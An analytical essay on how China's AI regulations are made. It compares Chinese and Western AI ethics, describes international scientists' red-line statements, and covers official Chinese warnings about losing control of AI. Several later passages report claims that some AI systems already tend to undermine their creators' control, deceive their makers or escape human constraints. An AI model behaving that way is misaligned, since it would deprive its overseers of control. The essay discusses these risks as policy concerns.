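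The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms began with the Party. In December 2016 the founder of ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. In September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. Until then the Party had been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but software chose which stories Toutiao featured.

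The rule also requires platforms that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Sociologists, among them Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying food delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for a long article about riders who ran red lights to meet the delivery times an algorithm set. The article went viral. Advisers told Sheehan that the article and the public outcry were the reason for the requirement. This is the best-documented case of Chinese academic research influencing a binding AI rule, but the research needed press coverage and public anger to have that effect.

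Companies can supply ideas too. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed replacing the word "deepfake" with "deep synthesis", which sounded less sinister. Sheehan found no earlier use of the new term in state media, and in 2022 the internet regulator put it in the title of a regulation. The regulator also adopted a broad definition that brought AI-written text under the rule, which may have been more than Tencent wanted.

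The origin of the algorithm registry, to which companies report how certain algorithms work, is less clear. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following a treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An expert whom the regulator consulted later pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by its own agencies. But Chinese officials had long kept registers of websites, and of blockchain services since 2019, so they could have thought of an algorithm registry without Liu's proposal or New York's example.

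Sheehan's method starts from finished rules, so it is biased towards ideas that succeeded. Officials may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, and the advice they ignore leaves no trace in the text. The stalled AI law shows how little effect scholars' work can have. In 2024 a group of legal scholars published a complete draft, the second version of their "Model Law on Artificial Intelligence", which has so far achieved less than one magazine article about delivery riders. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the scholars borrowed from the European Union's AI Act and from rulings of the Guangzhou Internet Court. The State Council had put an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but postponed it while dealing with the economy.

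### Who advises and who comments

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) names four scholars who stand out in the debate: the law professor Zhang Linghan, Sun Ping, and the public policy specialists Xue Lan and Liang Zheng. Sheehan later added the AI scientist Zeng Yi. None of the five is primarily a philosopher, and the expert committee behind the 2019 principles had a similar make-up.

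This is partly because officials seek the expertise they lack. The internet regulator knows how to police online content but knows less about law and technology, so it asks for help with those. The head of the bureau in charge of a draft may also turn to experts he or she already knows. The pattern holds even for ethics documents. On 19 May 2026 the standards committee TC260 published new ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). China Daily reported that month on an AI ethics guideline, apparently the same one, and the people who explained it included Zhang Linghan and Zhou Jingren, an Alibaba executive. Zhang stressed that human leadership must not be weakened.

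Philosophers mostly comment from outside the rule-making process. Duan Weiwen, who runs a research centre at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is among the most prominent. MERICS reports that he wants ethicists to work on particular uses of a technology instead of issuing abstract prescriptions, and the public to take part in oversight. The Review Measures encourage people to assess risks by "application scenarios", but European law also sorts AI by use, so the match is weak evidence of his influence. The Measures reflect his second demand less, since they treat public participation as a matter of education.

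Guo Rui of Renmin University, who also advises the government, urged companies to set up ethics committees, and the Measures now require them. This requirement, too, may have other sources. Hospitals had such committees long before, and an industry pledge drafted in 2019 already called for ethical reviews, as Gal noted in the essay for Nesta.

The philosophers' clearest success is the term "responsible innovation", which they brought to China and which later appeared among the purposes of the ethics review rules. But a statement of purpose does not require a company to do anything specific. Sun Ping and her colleagues showed officials who was being harmed, how, and why, and findings like these are much easier to turn into a duty. A philosopher who spent a year in a hospital recording when nurses override triage software might have the same effect.

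The Review Measures require every AI ethics committee to include someone with expertise in ethics, so philosophers may end up influencing individual projects more than they influenced the rules.

### Four explanations of what the rules contain

Scholars are only one possible source of the rules' content. Officials could also have copied international principles, or written the rules to protect the Party's idea of social order or to help the AI industry. We would expect different content in the texts under each explanation.

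| Explanation | What the texts should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Domestic scholarship | Ideas that Chinese scholars published first and that foreign lists and Party documents lack |
| International borrowing | The same topics as earlier foreign lists, including the politically awkward ones |
| Social order | The earliest and strictest duties on systems that shape public opinion, and few limits on the state |
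| Industrial policy | Help for companies, mild penalties, and final versions softer than the drafts |

The prediction about domestic scholarship is mostly wrong, at least for philosophy. The rules leave out Li Bocong's demand that stakeholders help make decisions, and they don't protect engineers who remonstrate with a manager. The main exception is "harmony". Gal, again writing for Nesta, considers it unique to China as a principle of AI ethics, while many of the other principles are at least in theory universal. The prediction is more accurate for sociologists, whose research informed the article on workers.

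Borrowing from abroad explains the topics of the ethics texts well. Geopolitechs finds the six review criteria of 2026 broadly in line with the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act, though Chinese practice puts more weight on control and risk prevention. But the 2019 committee left out the awkward topics, democratic values and the right to challenge a decision. Qiao-Franco (2023), in *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics*, adds that shared words such as privacy and fairness rest on different philosophical assumptions in China. That may be so, but culture cannot fully explain why Chinese privacy rules restrict companies much more than the police, and politics is a simpler explanation.

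Borrowing from abroad is also a poor explanation for the first binding rules. Recommendation algorithms were not a major topic in foreign debates about AI governance, and nobody abroad talked about "deep synthesis". Sheehan reports that Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act but could not wait for it.

The Party's concern with social order explains those rules much better. They came first, deal mainly with online content, and require platforms to adjust lists of trending topics by hand. The second half of the prediction also holds, because the rules protect citizens from companies but hardly at all from the state. Sheehan ranks control of information first among the government's goals, ahead of dealing with AI's social effects and leading the world in the technology.

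Qiao-Franco and van Beek partly disagree. They think practical technical, economic and social needs drive AI policy, and that references to Party ideology mostly signal loyalty. This is plausible for ethics review, and Sheehan agrees that Xi does not seem to manage the details, but it is less plausible for recommendation algorithms. When the *People's Daily* attacked Toutiao, the Party was defending its power to choose the news, which was a practical interest as well as a matter of doctrine.

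The social order explanation can be stretched too far. Someone could say that the article on delivery riders prevents strikes and that the limits on chatbot companions protect families. If every protection counts as keeping order, no text could count as evidence against the explanation. In the riders' case, there is evidence of a motive to protect riders as well as a motive to keep order, since regulators told platforms to treat riders better while police detained strike leaders.

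Industrial policy accounts for how strict the rules are. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 2017 plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030 and to build a trillion-yuan industry. The Review Measures put a chapter on services and promotion, with extra support for small companies, before any duties, and they set no fines of their own. The 2023 rule on generative AI was softened, as this explanation predicts. The April draft required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of a language model could guarantee, and the final version that July was much less restrictive. But a government that cared only about the industry would hardly have banned virtual partners for everyone under 18, since companies could have sold them.

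These explanations are compatible because each accounts for something different about the rules. Most of the topics in the ethics texts came from foreign lists. Worries about public opinion determined which systems regulators dealt with first, and industrial policy limited the burden on companies. Chinese scholars contributed particular terms and clauses. Lawyers, engineers and sociologists influenced a number of the duties, which would be different or missing without their work. The philosophers had less effect, and without them the rules would probably look much the same except for the absence of the term "responsible innovation".

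### When policy shapes scholarship

Officials also influence scholars. In an interview with the *People's Daily*, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*, Xue Lan calls better global governance of AI an important part of "practicing GGI". GGI is the Global Governance Initiative, a diplomatic programme that Xi announced in 2025. Xue has studied governance for decades, so his interest in it did not come from Xi, but he presents his subject as part of an official programme. Scholars have little choice about this in the Party's newspaper, so the interview is better evidence of public language than of what Xue thinks.

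State funding has a more lasting effect. The 2017 plan called for more research on the legal, ethical and social questions that AI raises, and the main state fund for social science has paid for some of it. Sheehan adds that few people in the debate will argue against the Party's ideology, although they can debate AI more freely than most subjects.

*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang 2025), a master's thesis from Helsinki, compares 844 articles on AI ethics by researchers in China with 598 from the EU. A language model sorted them by topic, and Jiang corrected its results against 78 papers sorted by hand. Jiang argues that national policy gives academics a general direction and sets limits they should not cross. Differences between the two regions cannot prove this, since culture or the technology itself could also produce them. The remedies that Jiang finds distinctive of Chinese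 scholars include "harmony and cooperation" and "long-term planning", which are also headings in the Beijing AI Principles of 2019. But four of the five Chinese papers that Jiang discusses under these remedies predate the principles, so some scholars may have had the ideas first.

Philosophers have noticed policy's influence on their own field. A report from Fudan University describes AI ethics as losing its academic orientation, the pursuit of "the laws of freedom", and turning towards law, institutions and engineering. The Fudan group has itself turned towards engineering by designing software.

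When scholars and rules use the same words, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. A professor may write about "controllable" AI because a state plan used the word, and then advise the committee that puts it in the next rule. Dates can sometimes show the direction of influence. Xi repeated the 2017 plan's phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in a 2018 speech, so a scholar who took it up later was probably following the state. Philosophers, however, wrote about responsible innovation six years before it appeared in a plan. Researchers could trace the first use of a few dozen such terms, as Sheehan did for "deep synthesis", searching academic journals as well as newspapers.

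## Where Chinese and Western thinking converge and where they differ

Using the same words is weak evidence that two countries agree, just as it is weak evidence that a scholar influenced a rule. Officials in Beijing and Brussels both want AI to be fair and to stay under human control. Whether the two sides agree depends on what each would have to do, or stop doing, to meet those goals.

Chinese and European privacy law partly converge on automated decisions. Since November 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has let people demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects them and refuse decisions made by software alone. European Union data protection law gives people similar rights. Employers in Shanghai and Berlin therefore have similar duties to an applicant whom their software rejects. The laws differ more when the police use the software, because Chinese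 law restrains police less than European law does.

### What Chinese scholars worry about

In *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* (2022), Junhua Zhu reviewed what Chinese academics had published on AI ethics. Zhu searched China's main academic database for "AI ethics" in leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020 and found 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu discarded 66 as irrelevant and read the other 262 line by line, recording the issues, real cases, remedies and guidelines each mentioned, along with the authors' gender and university.

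Privacy was the most common issue, with 99 articles, followed by equality (95), threats to human agency (88), responsibility (58) and security (50). On equality, the scholars usually complained that shopping platforms charge customers different prices for the same product. They also wrote about unequal access to AI and the power of large technology companies, but mentioned discrimination by sex, age or race only briefly. Nearly half of the passages on security concerned national security.

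Zhu concludes that Chinese scholars have mostly the same worries about existing AI as their colleagues abroad. Like the international guidelines, they also pay little attention to sustainability or solidarity. But the counts cover topics rather than positions, so a scholar who objects to Facebook's use of data and one who objects to police cameras would both fall under privacy.

The scholars disagreed more about AI that might one day match or surpass people. One school insisted that humans must remain at the centre of ethics. Another, including Song Bing, argued that Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism never put humans at the centre, and that Chinese people are therefore less afraid of AI as a possible moral agent. The evidence for the last claim is mixed. Zhu cites two studies of Chinese online opinion. One found many people worried about humanity's future, while the other found mostly talk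 about economic potential.

Of the 262 articles, 166 proposed remedies. Among these, 69 proposed new laws, 52 proposed ethical principles, and 73 proposed new institutions or procedures, such as review committees, audits and penalties. Zhu takes this as a clear preference for binding rules, but the gap between 69 and 52 is modest, and many articles proposed several remedies. The preference is also not unique to China, since Western critics have long accused companies of using voluntary guidelines to avoid regulation.

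The review covers essentially one year of articles, from before chatbots became popular, and a search for "governance" instead of "ethics" might have found different ones. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the natural sciences or engineering, and the people who build AI in China may hold different views.

### Comparing official documents

Several studies compare official texts. In one, *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne argue that the apparent consensus on AI principles can hide different meanings, because people from different moral traditions may disagree about which questions to ask. The warning is useful, although some of the contrasts they draw between the Chinese and European lists of principles depend on translation.

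Di Toro finds that European and Chinese texts on AI describe human beings differently. The European guidelines of 2019 give humans a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy". A position paper that China's foreign ministry issued in 2022 calls for "people-centered" AI but does not mention primacy, an omission Di Toro connects with China's philosophical traditions. The difference has little practical effect, because China's Ethical Norms of 2021 already required AI to remain under human control.

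*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) counts themes in documents from 2017 to 2024. Du describes the European Union's approach as rights-based, the American one as market-driven and the Chinese one as state-centred. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the Chinese references to regulatory approaches. Such counts show what drafters write about, but a document can mention legislation often without creating any duty. The European Union had a general AI law by 2024, and China still does not have one.

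According to Junhua Zhu, Zeng Yi proposed "harmonious symbiosis" as a core value for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and government representatives supported him, but others would not accept "harmony" or the Chinese diplomatic phrase "a community with a shared future for mankind". All 193 member states adopted a final text that refers instead to "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The text kept some of the substance of Zeng's proposal, including a statement that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and nature.

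### Five questions

The table below compares Chinese thinkers and rules with European responsible innovation and with alignment research, much of it from American and British laboratories.

| Question | Chinese thinkers | Chinese rules | Responsible innovation | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Li Bocong: everyone in the project; Confucians: each person according to their roles | Mainly the company or institution | Innovators, funders and society together | Mainly the developer |
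| When does ethics enter? | Li: when people plan the project; Fudan group: from design onwards | Before the project starts, then at regular reviews | From the start of research | During training, testing and use |
| Who takes part? | Li: all stakeholders | Experts, officials and companies; the public mostly learns about it | The public and affected groups | Mostly researchers, plus people who rate answers |
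| What counts as harm? | Damage to people, places and relationships | Damage to people, the environment and public order | Any unwelcome effect, including a purpose people reject | AI acting against what people intend or value |
| Must AI stay under human control? | Disputed | Yes, always | People should steer technology; no special rule for AI | Usually yes, but researchers disagree about how |

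The Chinese and Western thinkers in the table agree most closely on timing, since all of them want ethics to begin before an accident. But the Chinese rules commit institutions to more, because an ethics committee in China can legally reject a project, while a European public dialogue is often only advisory.

Nationality is a poor guide to people's views on who should take part in decisions about technology. Li Bocong, who wants residents near a proposed plant to help make decisions about it, is closer to European responsible innovation than to his own government's Review Measures. Alignment researchers, like the Chinese officials, leave most decisions to experts. Exceptions include a 2023 experiment in which the American company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model.

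Alignment researchers also have the narrowest idea of harm. A hiring system that ranks women below equally able men may be doing what its owner wants. Li Bocong would ask who approved that aim, European advocates of responsible innovation would consult the applicants, and a Chinese ethics committee should examine the training data. Alignment researchers can address this harm only if "what people value" includes the values of the women whom the system rejects.

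Chinese rules demand stricter human control of AI than some Chinese thinkers would. The Fudan philosophers would give a superintelligence a vote, while Zeng would leave the final decision to people. Zeng also wants AI to care about people. Western researchers similarly disagree about whether to rely on an AI's obedience or on its good values.

### What scientists have signed together

The best evidence of convergence on advanced AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Chinese and Western scientists began in 2023. The founders include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Each meeting ends with a statement that both sides sign.

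The first statement, made near Oxford in 2023, was a general call for cooperation, and later ones made more specific requests. In Beijing in March 2024 the signatories asked for "red lines" against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September they proposed international agreements for emergencies and research into ways of checking safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025 they said some systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They wanted compulsory safety evaluations and an international body to coordinate standards for the red lines.

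The most recent statement concerns more immediate dangers. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities. They called on governments to coordinate against such attacks and against the use of AI to create biological weapons.

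These red lines are much more definite than a shared belief in safety, because each rules something out. Four of the seven members of the committee behind China's 2019 Governance Principles have signed at least one of the statements: Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun and Gao Qiqi. Two employees of a research institute under the industry ministry signed in Shanghai. But Li Bocong, Wang Guoyu and the Fudan philosophers are not on the lists of signatories for the first four meetings. Agreement on these dangers seems to have come through computer scientists and policy specialists more than through China's philosophy of engineering.

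The signatories also speak only for themselves. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), a related report whose steering committee includes Bengio, Yao and Xue, states that contributors' views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. Zhang Peng, who heads the Chinese AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing red lines. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) says that in November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This need not break the red line if people approve each step, but outsiders cannot check whether they do, so the verification research that the scientists requested in Venice would matter more than another signature.

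The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 goes further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. The Nation's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported that more than 800 people had signed it by the day of its release. A Chinese scientist who signs it accepts a halt to development and public consent as a condition for resuming it, neither of which the Chinese government has accepted. Zeng's call for slower development is milder, but in People's Daily (2026) he also asked for an international institution with the power to carry out its decisions.

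### Official warnings about loss of control

On 17 July 2026 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan on international AI ethics governance under the joint guidance of China's industry ministry. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists five areas in which countries should act:

- ethics throughout an AI system's life;
- risk controls that vary with the type and level of risk;
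- agile governance;
- cooperation along industrial chains;
- a favourable social environment.

Under the plan, countries are to act "in light of their national conditions", so a government could endorse it without changing anything. The ministry's own promises include sharing technology that explains AI decisions or reduces bias, and bringing science and technology ethics into the national education system. The education promise is the easiest to check. The plan shares the general aims of many Western texts, but Xinhua mentions no red lines or means of enforcement.

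Xi Jinping opened the same conference. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, quotes him as saying that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, considers this his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. She points out that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, so it was unclear to her whether China's leaders were worried about alignment as safety researchers use the term.

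In November, a writer using the name Qing Yuan was more explicit in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. This describes the alignment problem, even if "control" means something else in other documents. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November.

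According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls Qing Yuan's warning about human extinction the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay's proposals are milder. Qing Yuan wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, and says that AI must always remain under human control and that people should shape its values with "the common values of all humanity", a Party phrase. But Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development. The essay recommends that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, though a warning about extinction would seem to justify starting with subjects more closely related to that danger.

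Scientists may have helped bring the idea into official language. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July about losing control of AI that improves itself. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests another reason, which is that officials could treat such risks as distant when Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the best, she argues, officials have more reason to share foreign concerns, or at least to show that they do. She adds that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models.

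### Differences that remain

Chinese officials disagree about public participation with European advocates of responsible innovation, and also with many Chinese scholars. In Junhua Zhu's sample, 39 articles proposed sharing governance more widely, especially with the public. The Review Measures did not include this. Western governments often ignore the public too, but the people affected can usually organise, publish their objections and go to court with less fear of the state.

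Chinese and Western scholars differ more sharply in how much they criticize the state. When the scholars in Zhu's sample gave examples of unethical AI, they named Google in 41 articles and Facebook in 32, but the Chinese companies ByteDance in only eight and Baidu in five. They wrote very little about government systems such as facial recognition for surveillance. Zhu suggests that scholars may avoid controversy or that journals may filter out criticism. Foreign cases, such as the victory of Google's AlphaGo over a champion at the board game Go, are also more famous, but that cannot explain why the scholars wrote so little about surveillance, because China's systems were well known.

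A principle constrains officials less if nobody can safely say that they have broken it. Western governments also protect themselves, since the European Union's AI Act exempts military and national security uses. But a German scholar can publish an argument that this exemption violates the government's own principles.

Chinese and Western thinking give social stability different weight. Suppose residents use an app to organise a lawful protest against a chemical plant. Under the Review Measures, the algorithm's power to mobilise people would be a reason for expert re-review. European law treats AI intended to influence elections as high-risk, but mainly to protect voters' choices, so an app that informed residents honestly would raise much less concern. Order has moral value because false rumours can start a riot, but people protesting against the plant may also be protecting lives.

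Chinese officials also present development as a duty. In *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Gu (2026) describe balancing development with security as a strength of Chinese governance. Qing Yuan makes the moral argument, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital for AI, and warning of a new historical injustice if poorer countries fall further behind. Delay can lead to deaths, since a clinic without a radiologist might save patients with software that a rich country is still debating.

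Western texts also favour growth, and the OECD's first principle includes it, but they less often treat a failure to innovate as a moral fault, as some of the business people in Changsha did. Governments outside China also give priority to development. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions before one international meeting on AI governance. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A duty to develop does not by itself justify every kind of AI, since a country can give clinics better software without racing to build a superintelligence.

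### Whose values?

Chinese writers reply that Western frameworks are political too. Qing Yuan accuses certain countries of bypassing the United Nations, forming small clubs and forcing "a single value standard" on others. Song Bing, whom Di Toro quotes, reads the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI as a plan to export European values. One article that Junhua Zhu reviews describes the European ethics guidelines as an attempt to gain power over international standards.

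They are right that such documents are political. Someone has to decide whether individual choice matters more than public order, and calling the result "trustworthy AI" can make that decision look technical. But the Commission was open about its aim, since its white paper refers explicitly to European rules and values. A principle may also be good even if a powerful institution promotes it for selfish reasons. For example, the right to challenge a decision is useful to a rejected job applicant in Changsha, whoever first wrote it down.

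Qing Yuan's alternative, respect for each country's choice of governance model, is political too. It protects poorer countries from rules they did not help write, but it also protects governments from criticism by outsiders and their own citizens. In DigiChina's forum, Johanna Costigan tests Beijing's commitment to this principle with the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model that uses traditional characters and data in its minority languages. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that effort, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

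Qing Yuan also contrasts American and European individualism with a balance between individual and public interests in developing countries. This contrast groups democracies such as India and Brazil with one-party states, and it obscures disagreement within China. In June 2026 another Party journal printed an essay by Yang Jianlei, who calls AI a tool without consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility, and dismisses the panic about machines replacing people. Five months later an essay in *Qiushi* warned of AI with goals of its own. Both essays can be right, since a tool without consciousness could still pursue the wrong goal, but they would lead a regulator to worry about different things.

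Others in China want a closer relationship with AI. Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's school of international studies, rejects rule by machines but hopes AI will become people's assistant, partner and constructive critic. He argues that AI reflects human thought, so people who deceive and fight one another should expect a dangerous relationship with it. In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, the Tsinghua economist David Daokui Li and his co-author Wu go further, describing AI as an emerging civilization with which humanity must coexist.

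The West is no more united. The Statement on Superintelligence opposes what leading American companies are trying to build, and European regulators accept restrictions that many American politicians reject. Some Western thinkers are also closer to Tang than to their Western peers. According to Di Toro, the Italian theologian Paolo Benanti wants humans and machines to become wise together, but insists that people take part in every decision because ethics cannot emerge from data alone.
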